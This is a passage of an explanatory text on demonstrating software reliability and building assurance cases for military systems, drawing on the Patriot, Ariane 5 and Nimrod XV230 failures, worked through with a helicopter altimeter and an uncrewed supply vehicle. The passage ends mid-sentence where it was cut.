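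Faster testing helps only some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a safety device that receives one input a month would need about 16 days of testing if testers can check an input in a tenth of a second. A digital flight-control system takes ten or more inputs every second, so testing it can't run much faster than real operation. Testers must also work out whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

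Littlewood and Strigini argue that the requirement is reasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems that could each cause one. Records from large numbers of copies in service have shown that some products reach very high reliability, but the official will not have those records until after the release.

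#### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Engineers protect against broken hardware by fitting spares, and some have tried to do the same for software. Separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on every answer. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together once in a million million runs. There are three pairs, so the voted system fails about three times in a million million runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Testers could check each version's failure rate with about three million clean runs, which would take five weeks at that speed. If the failures are independent, five weeks of testing would therefore seem enough to support a claim of one failure in 100 million hours.

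The calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the failure rate of the same system could be anything from zero to about one in 100 per hour. Testers also cannot confirm independence in a reasonable time. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of continuous testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

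Knight and Leveson also found direct evidence against independence. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict, so they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the finding, although there was some debate about the credibility of these experiments. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the result to teams making similar mistakes and to some inputs being harder than others for everybody.

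Even a few hard inputs can make versions fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on about one hard input in 100, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times as often. In the experiments, writing several versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would imply.

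### When testing can be enough

Very few military systems need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and a more modest target takes much less testing to demonstrate. Ashmore (2014) argues for measuring reliability where possible in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He works at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and begins with the drawbacks of not measuring.

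Ashmore imagines a system in which a software component and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part could cause the accident by failing alone. The mechanical part fails with probability one in 100 and the third part with probability one in 100,000. Analysts commonly give the software an implausibly small failure probability, such as 10^−31. The software and its back-up then appear never to fail together, so engineers spend their money improving the third part. But if the best figure anyone can justify for the software is one in 100, the two fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as the third part fails, so the engineers have been improving the wrong component. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is enough to show this.

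He also shows that such estimates sometimes take little computing time. Supporting a failure probability of one in a million per demand at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. His team built an automatic test environment for a control algorithm already in service, and it ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that rate, a modest 32-core machine would finish 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes. In less than a day, it could also try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags, making a statistical estimate unnecessary.

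Ashmore acknowledges that the tests cannot show that the specification was wrong or that people will use the software badly. Each kind of input must also be as common in the tests as it would be in service. For software that runs continuously, 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing, which he says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility". His argument is convincing for small, self-contained functions, but much less so for all of a fighter's flight software.

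Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after twenty years and accepted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment. If the program that checks the answers has the same misunderstanding as the program that produces them, a billion passes are little better evidence than a thousand. They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that nobody can ever justify a figure better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They hold that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

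#### Adding a modest prior belief

The ignorant observer ignores everything engineers know about a system, while an observer with a detailed prior belief can build almost any conclusion into it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a method between these two. An expert gives only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000", and the analysis assumes the worst about everything the expert did not say.

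An expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst case is that it fails exactly that often if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0105, more than twenty times the expert's figure, and most of it comes from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong. But a system that always fails cannot pass a single test. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case if the expert is wrong is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, and the tests have made even that less likely. The overall chance of failure falls to 0.000573, close to the expert's 0.0005. After the same 50 tests, an observer with no prior belief would put the chance at 1 in 52, or 0.019.

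The improvement depends on the expert's confidence being justified. With the same formula, an expert who was only 90% confident would reach about 0.0013 after 50 tests. The claim can also never become better than the expert's original one in 2,000, however many demands the system handles without a failure, because in the worst case its failure probability is exactly that. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the software having no faults at all. This is plausible for a very simple program that its developers have mathematically checked, but hard to defend for a large one.

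The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The plant's engineers reviewed the wider safety case and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler, hardware-based backup system. Regulators accepted the less strict requirement on evidence about how the developers had built and checked the software. After they had licensed the reactor, statistically representative testing supported one in 1,000 at high confidence. Relaxing the requirement had solved much of the problem, and this is often easier than proving that software is more reliable.

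### When a long record does not carry over

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to reuse an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logged about 100 million hours of use without a failure. That is ample for many purposes, but it counts as evidence only if inputs occur with the same frequencies in the new use as in the old, the logs captured every failure, and the chance of failure stays constant over time.

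Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the new use must be distributed identically to those in the service record, not merely similarly. They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when an engineer types a particular combination of inputs to enter maintenance mode. The service record leaves out these episodes because nobody thought them relevant. If the new use occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the record. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

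Taken literally, the requirement for identical inputs would disqualify nearly every service record, since no two deployments are the same. Simple protection systems that return to a fixed starting state after every demand come closest to meeting it. For anything more complicated, an official can reasonably use the record only after asking which differences could matter, and the developer should have to show that it looked for them. Two famous failures happened because people did not work out the consequences of such a difference.

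#### The Patriot at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to guide missiles against aircraft and other missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, investigated the software in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

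The Patriot's computer kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into a number with a decimal part, and it could store only 24 binary digits. The conversion introduced an error of less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick, but the errors added up, so the converted time became less accurate the longer the system ran without a restart.

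The radar used this time to calculate a *range gate*, the small region of the sky in which it should look for the missile again. The error in its position was roughly the time error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's figures correspond to a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
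| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the shift was large enough to put a Scud outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was almost 700 metres off.

The Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and to stay at one site for only a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. In Saudi Arabia, it sat in permanent positions and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 mph. Under the original conditions, the running times were too short and the targets too slow for the error to matter much.

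Testers could not have discovered this by counting hours without a failure. Suppose they had run the Patriot for 1,000 sessions of eight hours each and tracked every target. With 8,000 failure-free hours, they would have used the 3/t rule to put the failure rate below about one in 2,700 hours, and they would have calculated at least a 96% chance that a battery could run for 100 hours without trouble. But any battery that ran that long would have lost track of Scuds after about 20 hours. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, and the Patriot's chance of failure depended on how long it had been running.

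Roltsch uses the Patriot as his example of an "aging bug", a fault that appears only as running time accumulates. He cites a study of NASA missions in which such faults made up 4.4% of software defects. He also describes automated tests that pack 5,000 hours of transactions into 25 hours. The system's clock still runs for only 25 hours in such a test, so the test would miss any fault that needs more running time to appear. Finding those faults takes a deliberately long test, like the one the Army ran after the war.

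More useful evidence did exist. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach that point after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit. They assumed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more.

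The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

#### The software that moved from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5

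The European rocket Ariane 5, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4, first flew on 4 June 1996 and exploded after about 40 seconds. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to an error in converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up much faster than Ariane 4. It became too big to fit in 16 bits, and the guidance unit shut itself down. An identical back-up unit running the same software had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

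The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The engineers had kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Their simulations of the complete flight also used software models in place of the real guidance units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. It concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed it, however many there were, because the rocket would not have reached a high enough horizontal speed at that point in the flight.

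### What resets the evidence

These cases suggest five changes after which an official should stop relying on the old count of clean hours until someone has shown that the change does not matter:

- A new version. The hours before any repair or added function belong to a different program. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so no single version had a long wartime record. Frequent updates cause the same trouble for AI agents, whose test evidence also has problems of its own.
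- A new place. A different climate, road surface, radio environment or flight path changes the inputs that the system receives, as it did for Ariane 5.
- A new user. Crews with less training, or crews who work under different rules, will press buttons in combinations that the test crews never tried. The software with the maintenance mode would fail in this way.
- A longer duration. A thousand patrols of eight hours contain no information about the ninth hour of any patrol.
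- A new opponent. This is the most damaging change for a military system, because the enemy chooses some of the inputs. If a jamming signal that defeats a missile turns up by chance once in a million test firings, the testers will rightly call it rare. An enemy who discovers the signal will transmit it at every missile.

Even when a change to a system resets its record, the old record may still support some confidence in the new version. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers in older fields build up trust through a series of small changes, each followed by a long period in service. They think this can work for software only if the interactions between its parts are few and simple enough for people to understand. The method of Bishop and colleagues suggests a way to use the old record after such a change. The hours of operation no longer count as tests of the new system, but they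 may justify some of the expert's prior confidence, which the developer would then have to defend in the assurance case.

For example, an air force might change only the colours on a missile launcher's display. An expert could still be 99% confident that the launcher fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, and 50 firings of the new version without a failure would support a figure close to that. If the air force used the same launcher against an enemy with a new type of jammer, the expert would have no such grounds for confidence. The 50 firings would then support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, and only if the testers had switched on a jammer of that type.

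## How an assurance case is built

The missile launcher's old record, the expert's confidence and the 50 new firings justify a conclusion about its safety only if somebody explains how they combine to support it. The developer writes this explanation down as an assurance case, which is called a safety case when it concerns safety. Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's requirements for safety management, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

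An argument is not compelling if a sceptical reader could accept all the evidence and still reasonably doubt the claim. It is not comprehensible if the official who must accept the risk cannot follow it. It is not valid if the evidence does not support the claim it is attached to, for example because the testers tested an older version of the system. A large archive of good test reports can fail on all three counts. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, complains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that safety cases too often store evidence without connecting it to the claim.

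The whole case for a complex system can be very large, so its owner also produces a *safety case report*, which summarises the argument at a particular point, such as just before the first trials. An official usually reads the report and looks up the evidence behind the points that worry them.

### Why accepted practice stopped being enough

Engineers used to assure a machine by documenting that they had followed accepted practice. After an accident, investigators studied what had happened and the industry adopted practices that would have prevented it (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). This method is effective for buildings, since most new houses resemble old ones. But it does little to uncover new kinds of failure, which become the main worry as systems grow less like their predecessors.

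British law changed for a similar reason. Until 1974, workplace safety rules were mostly specific instructions for each industry, which officials had written after accidents and could not keep up to date with technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act set goals instead and left employers to decide how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but many high-risk industries adopted them. In 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases for offshore platforms. Cullen saw a safety case as a way for the operator to show itself, as well as a regulator, that its activities were safe.

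Accepted practice has a good record where conditions are stable. Rushby notes that nobody has traced a serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements, although investigators have traced some to wrong requirements. The Military Aviation Authority says that commercial aviation can manage with separate safety arguments from the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline because all three work in a well-understood setting. A military helicopter, by contrast, might carry passengers in Hampshire one month and land troops in a desert the next.

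The guidelines for airliner software let developers use alternative methods if they can explain why these would achieve the same objectives. Rushby points out that this is hard to do because the guidelines do not explain why their own methods are adequate. An assurance case explains why the chosen methods are adequate.

### The two notations

An author can write the argument as numbered paragraphs or a table, but readers of a long document easily get lost in the cross-references, so many authors draw it as a diagram. The two common notations are Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York.

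The Military Aviation Authority works through an argument that aircrew are competent for their tasks. They are competent because they are qualified, because they have flown recently enough to stay in practice, and because examiners assess them periodically. Each reason becomes a smaller claim with its own evidence, such as course reports, monthly logbook checks and the results of check flights. The elements look like this in the two notations:

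| What the author records | CAE | GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Claim (ellipse) | Goal (rectangle) | All aircrew are competent for their tasks |
| Why the items below are enough | Argument (rounded box) | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue from qualification, recent practice and assessment |
| What somebody observed, tested or proved | Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) | Course reports and logbooks |
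| The scope or meaning of a statement | Text in the claim or argument | Context (box with rounded ends) | The crew roles and tasks that the claim covers |
| Something taken as true here | Text in the argument | Assumption (oval marked A) | Outside schools report any shortfall in their training |
| Why the approach is reasonable | Text in the argument | Justification (oval marked J) | Qualified crews lose skills if they do not fly |
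| A claim still without an argument | A claim with nothing below it | Diamond under the goal | Crews follow their orders on every flight |

CAE arrows run upwards, from the evidence to the claim it supports, while GSN arrows run downwards, from a goal to whatever supports it. GSN also has a separate arrow with a hollow head that connects a goal to its context. Rushby considers the difference in emphasis more important. A CAE author might write half a page on why three smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, whereas a GSN author would more often state the strategy in one line and rely on the diagram to show the structure.

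Both methods include reusable pieces of argument. For example, an author can argue that an aircraft is safe by showing that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. This argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode. CAE's guidance lists such conditions for each type of step. GSN has patterns for larger parts of an argument, with questions that the author should ask before using them.

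In either notation, two readers can understand the same diagram differently. Rushby complains that several elements are not exactly defined, and in 2015 GSN users were still debating what context boxes mean. If one team writes "the brakes stop the vehicle in 6 m" for a dry road and another team uses that claim for a wet one, the diagram can look complete even though the argument is wrong. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own example in PowerPoint, and thinks that designers, operators and maintainers working together will always produce a sounder argument than one expert in safety-case software.

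### Building the argument from the top

Suppose an army wants its transport helicopters to land troops at night. The assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "the helicopter is acceptably safe for this operation in this environment". The Military Aviation Authority advises recording the aircraft and its extra equipment, the acceptable risk, the operations and the environments as context. If somebody proposes landing on ships years later, they can then see that the existing argument doesn't cover it.

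British military practice then divides the top claim in two. One part is that the aircraft is *safe to operate*, which concerns its design and condition. The other is that people *operate it safely*, which concerns crews, orders, supervision and landing sites. Both must be true, because an untrained crew can kill its passengers even in a sound helicopter.

Engineers next list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each one, and record the results in a *hazard log*, which they update throughout the system's life. The people who will fly and maintain the helicopter should help compile the log, because they know how crews really use it. One hazard would be that the helicopter is lower than its crew believes.

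The author must then show, for each hazard, that designers have removed it or that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This argument depends on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. In its worked example, the Military Aviation Authority marks this assumption explicitly and asks for a justification elsewhere in the case. It also warns that people often miss hazards that involve both design and use, such as a design weakness that is tolerable only because crews follow a procedure, or a likely crew mistake that is tolerable only because of a design feature.

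### Software safety requirements and the York principles

If software can contribute to a hazard, the author has to say what the software must do to prevent it. For this reason, DASA, Australia's military aviation safety regulator, treats software safety as part of system safety. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) distinguishes requirements on the whole system, requirements that arise from decisions made during development, and the failure rates each requirement must meet.

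In the helicopter, a radar altimeter measures height above the ground. Its software could contribute to the hazard by overstating the height. Understating it might make the crew abandon a landing, but wouldn't cause them to fly into the ground. The requirement might be that below 50 m the display never shows a height more than 3 m above the true one, and that it goes blank within a second if the altimeter cannot measure the height.

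Researchers at York have condensed their approach to software safety arguments into five principles, often called "4+1" because the last one governs how thoroughly to apply the others:

1. *Define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's hazards.* A requirement that the altimeter be "accurate" would miss the difference between a reading that is too high and one that is too low.
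2. *Preserve the intent of those requirements as designers break them down.* Suppose the designers take ten readings a second and display the average of the last twenty to stop the number flickering. The average lags about a second behind the true height. If the helicopter is descending at 4 metres per second, the display reads about 4 m too high. Every module meets its own specification, and the altimeter breaks the original requirement.
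3. *Show that the software satisfies the requirements.* This is where tests and proofs of the finished program come in.
4. *Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces.* If a programmer adds a self-test that freezes the display for three seconds, the helicopter can descend 12 m on an old reading. Ariane 5 had a fault of this type: its guidance units shut down because of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off.
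5. *Match the confidence in all of this to the software's contribution to risk.* An altimeter that helps crews who can see the ground needs less evidence than one that they rely on alone in a dust cloud.

A developer can satisfy the third principle completely and still have an unsafe altimeter, because satisfying a requirement does not help if the requirement is wrong or lost its intent when it was broken down into more detailed ones. An argument organised around these principles concerns the particular program and its hazards rather than how carefully the developer worked. Habli and colleagues call this a *product-based* argument.

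### What each kind of evidence can support

The author should decide what evidence each claim needs before collecting any. Otherwise, according to the Military Aviation Authority, each department gathers the documents it already has, and the author writes the best argument those documents allow. The Authority calls this an "apologetic" safety case. Evidence should include activities as well as paperwork. A logbook supports the claim that a pilot is in practice only if a supervisor regularly checks it, so in its example the Authority also asks for proof of the checks.

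**Testing** supports claims about what the system did under the test conditions. If the inputs are representative of service, the results can also support a claimed failure rate. Habli and colleagues cite about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as the lowest rate that testers can generally demonstrate before release. Engineers also deliberately introduce faults, such as disconnecting the altimeter's antenna. If the display then goes blank within a second, that is good evidence of how the software handles the fault, but not of how often antennas come loose.

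**Analysis and proof** can cover cases that nobody tested. A calculation can show how much distance a vehicle needs to stop on a wet road, and a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. For the altimeter, a proof might establish that the display never exceeds the sensor's reading by more than 3 m, but not that the reading is right when dust covers the antenna. The result is only as reliable as the specification and the engineers' model of the world outside the program.

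Service history is the most realistic evidence because it includes real users and their mistakes. It supports a claim only to the extent that the old use resembles the new one and people reported the failures. The Ministry of Defence lets projects use data from civil certifiers or other nations to reduce their own analyses and trials, if the safety case justifies it. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5012*, its regulation on safety assessments of aircraft designs, tells engineers to address any differences between the environment and usage the certifiers considered and those the aircraft will meet.

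**Process compliance** is the weakest evidence for a failure rate, although many software standards rely on it. These standards require more rigorous methods for more dangerous functions, partly because nobody can test for very low failure rates. Habli and colleagues see a large gap in this reasoning, since good tools and methods do not necessarily produce a program that fails as rarely as it should. According to the airliner software guidelines in use when they wrote, developing software to a given level did not imply any failure rate. Habli and colleagues also quote John McDermid, another York researcher, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter levels lead to fewer failures, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. A good process does support trust in other evidence. If a developer keeps strict control of software versions, an official has better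 reason to believe that the program in the test report is the program in the helicopter.

**Expert judgment** is needed for questions that cannot be settled with other kinds of evidence, such as whether the list of hazards is complete or whether a test landing was realistic. It is much less useful for numbers. Bishop and colleagues calculated that an expert's 1% doubt about a failure rate can outweigh the rate itself. An author who relies on judgment should name the expert and record the expert's reasons, so that someone with different experience can disagree with them.

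Most claims need several kinds of evidence. A claim that an altimeter never reads too high might rest on a proof for the program, flight tests for the antenna, and service history for how dust accumulates. Three flight tests over the same smooth runway would support the claim much less.

### A separate argument for confidence

The author also has to argue for how much the evidence can be trusted. Suppose the altimeter stayed within its limits on all 500 test approaches. The safety argument uses this as evidence that the software meets its requirement. The confidence argument covers whether the testers measured the true height accurately, flew over the kinds of ground that crews will meet, and tested the version the army is buying. In the York approach, a small black square on the link between two elements of a GSN diagram refers the reader to a separate argument about why that link holds.

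Habli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance, since a system that fails on average once in 10,000 hours might fail tomorrow or in ten years. The second comes from ignorance, since the engineers may be wrong about the figure of 10,000. A better height gauge on the test range would make the claim about landings more credible without making any landing safer. If an assurance case mixes the argument that the helicopter is safe with the argument that the evidence is credible, a reader who finds a calibration certificate missing cannot easily tell whether the helicopter is dangerous or its safety is only unproven.

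Rushby found the same distinction in the airliner guidelines when he reconstructed the argument behind the section on checking the software's high-level requirements. Two of the section's objectives directly support the conclusion that these requirements correctly represent the system's requirements, because together they ensure that nothing is missing or extra. One of the other five objectives is that the requirements should be verifiable. A verifiable requirement can still be wrong, but reviewers can check it properly, which gives more reason to trust their verdict. Rushby calls this kind of objective a *confidence claim*.

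### From the software to the operation

In defence, different organisations argue for different parts of a system, and their cases have to fit together. For British military aircraft there are four levels:

| Level | Typical claim | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The display never shows a height more than 3 m too great | The software developer |
| Equipment | The altimeter is safe to fit and use within stated limits | The organisation that supplies the altimeter |
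| Platform | The helicopter is safe to operate within defined limits | The authority responsible for its airworthiness |
| Operation | The helicopter is safe to operate and its crews operate it safely | The senior commander or manager responsible for the flying |

The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 5013* (2022) requires a safety assessment for equipment, which supports the assessment of the aircraft or the operational case. For the whole aircraft, the responsible engineer combines the equipment and weapons assessments with evidence about how everything works together. The resulting *type airworthiness safety assessment* also identifies the limits and procedures that keep the design safe, and it must justify any off-the-shelf software.

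The operational case is the *air system safety case*. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* requires the case to have one owner at any time, and the user must take it over before anybody risks their life in service flying. The smallest drones do not need an operational case. Test flying has its own case, because a helicopter that is safe with specialist test pilots over a closed range may not be safe with an ordinary squadron. If two organisations fly the same helicopter for different purposes, each needs its own operational case, although they can share much of the evidence.

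Each level passes its unproven conditions to the next. The altimeter's supplier may have shown that it works only when its antenna is clean. The aircraft's engineers then add an instruction to clean the antenna before every night flight, and the squadron has to show that somebody does it. If the squadron moves to a desert where a single landing dirties the antenna again, the operational argument fails, although nothing in the software, equipment or platform assessments has changed. The Ministry's claim that Ajax was safe if soldiers maintained it correctly depended on such a condition.

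The Military Aviation Authority found that people had often confused these levels. They called the equipment assessment the "equipment safety case" and treated it as the whole case, so training, maintenance and landing sites received much less attention. Starting early is part of the solution. The owner should have an outline of the whole argument while the project is still a concept, when designers can remove a hazard cheaply. Once the helicopter is in service, the usual remedy is to restrict how crews may use it.

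### A supply vehicle on a base road

The same method works for a much smaller system. An army base wants an uncrewed vehicle to carry supplies along a road that soldiers also use on foot. The developer claims that, in daylight and below 20 km/h, the vehicle will hit a person less than once in 10,000 operating hours. In 1,000 hours on a test road, it hit nobody, and neither the observers nor its recorder detected a near miss.

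By the 3/n rule, those hours support an upper limit of about one strike in 333 hours, which is thirty times too high. Instead of driving for another 29,000 hours, the developer adds two devices that work independently of the driving software. A speed limiter cuts the motor when the wheels reach 18 km/h. A stop system, with its own laser scanner, processor and power supply, applies the brakes if anything as large as a crouching person enters the vehicle's path.

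The claim allows fewer than 10 strikes per 100,000 hours, and the developer divides this allowance among the hazards. All the numbers are invented.

- **Top claim.** The vehicle strikes a person less than once in 10,000 hours, in daylight and below 20 km/h.
  - Context: build standard 2 with software release 1.4, fully loaded or empty, on the 3 km supply road of one base. A strike is any contact with a person.
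  - Argument: a strike can happen through any of four hazards, so their rates add up. They may total 9 strikes per 100,000 hours, which leaves a little in reserve.
  - Assumption: there is no fifth hazard of any size. Evidence: drivers, guards and soldiers who walk along the road reviewed the list.
  - **Claim 1.** The vehicle drives into a person whom it had room to avoid fewer than 3 times per 100,000 hours.
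    - Argument: this happens only if the driving software makes a mistake and the stop system fails on the same occasion.
    - Claim 1.1. The software makes such a mistake fewer than 3 times in 1,000 hours. Evidence: the 1,000 clean test hours.
    - Claim 1.2. When the software makes such a mistake, the stop system fails less than once in 100 times. Evidence: 300 track runs towards a dummy without a failure, and an analysis of the wiring that found no shared parts except the brake discs.
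    - Unsupported: the stop system's performance in situations that confuse the driving software, including fog and low sun, which both occur in daylight.
  - **Claim 2.** The vehicle strikes a person because it is going too fast less than once per 100,000 hours.
    - Argument: the software must demand too much speed and the limiter must fail. The developer pessimistically counts every such event as a strike.
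    - Claim 2.1. The software demands more than 18 km/h fewer than 3 times in 1,000 hours. Evidence: the same test hours, in which the recorder never logged a demand for more than 18 km/h.
    - Claim 2.2. The limiter fails less than once in 300 times. Evidence: 900 bench trials without a failure, and a mathematical proof of its short program.
  - **Claim 3.** The vehicle strikes a person who steps out too close for it to stop fewer than 3 times per 100,000 hours.
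    - Evidence: brake tests show that the loaded vehicle stops from 20 km/h in 5.5 m.
    - Unsupported: how often people step out closer than that.
  - **Claim 4.** The vehicle moves off into somebody standing against it fewer than 2 times per 100,000 hours.
    - Argument: a loader walks round the vehicle and then presses a release button before it can move.
    - Evidence: written orders, and tests showing that the vehicle stays still until someone presses the button.
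    - Unsupported: whether loaders really walk round it.
  - **Claim 5.** The vehicle operates only under the stated conditions.
    - Evidence: for speed, the limiter results under Claim 2. For daylight, 300 trials at dusk in which a light sensor stopped the vehicle every time.

The limiter has the strongest support. It is a simple device, 900 one-minute trials take only 15 hours, and its figure holds even if every speeding incident injures somebody. Claim 1 has weaker support because the 300 track runs measured how often the stop system misses an ordinary dummy, while the case depends on how often it misses people whom the driving software has also missed. Multiplying 3 software mistakes in 1,000 hours by one stop-system failure in 100 gives 3 strikes per 100,000 hours, but a soldier crouching behind a crate might be hard for both systems to detect. If the stop system failed after one in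 ten of the software's mistakes, the vehicle would hit 30 people per 100,000 hours, three times the whole allowance. The developer therefore needs track runs that recreate the situations that are hardest for the software.

The confidence argument can undermine Claim 1 as well. Suppose ten people an hour walked along the test road and sixty an hour use the road on the base. If the danger rises in proportion to the number of people, 1,000 test hours are worth only about 167 hours on the base, and Claim 1 would support only a bound of 18 strikes per 100,000 hours. If the recorder had logged five occasions when the vehicle drove at a person who then jumped clear, the bound on the software's mistakes would rise to about 10.5 per 1,000 hours, even though nobody was hurt. Claim 1 alone would then exceed the allowance. The case also combines four bounds that each have 95% confidence, so the confidence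 that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

Further testing of the two devices would not support Claim 3, because even a perfect stop system needs 5.5 m to stop the truck. The developer could film the road and count how often people step out within 5.5 m of a truck. If that happens once a week, and trucks use the road for 40 hours a week, it would happen 2,500 times per 100,000 hours, and the vehicle would be allowed to hit somebody in only three of those cases. It would be better for the base to fence off a walkway, or for the developer to set the limiter to 10 km/h near the barracks, which would reduce the stopping distance to less than 2 m.

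To support Claim 4, somebody has to watch the loaders at work, preferably on a wet evening at the end of a shift. If the base builds the fence, the developer has to add it to the context, along with evidence that soldiers keep the gate shut.

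## How to test an assurance case

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out aboard XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft on a mission over Afghanistan, and killed all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the summary of his 2009 Nimrod Review, he concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

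### The Nimrod safety case

The most likely cause was a fuel tank overflowing during air-to-air refuelling, not a broken part. The fuel probably escaped through a valve that releases excess fuel, ran back along the fuselage and entered a compartment called a dry bay, where it met a very hot air duct. Engineers had created this danger in three steps. They added the duct in about 1969, then in about 1979 an air-conditioning pack that kept it hot in flight, and in about 1989 permanent refuelling equipment.

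There is still some doubt about the cause, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded to the Review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave thought a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source of the fuel. But the safety case was wrong about the risks from both leaks and the duct, so the criticism of it holds under either explanation.

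BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (with no risk rating). Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both Open and Unclassified.

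At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully, then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without having read any of the reports. An official who saw three organisations behind the safety case might have thought that three sets of engineers had examined the duct, but none had assessed it properly.

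The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the case that were wrong about the aircraft:

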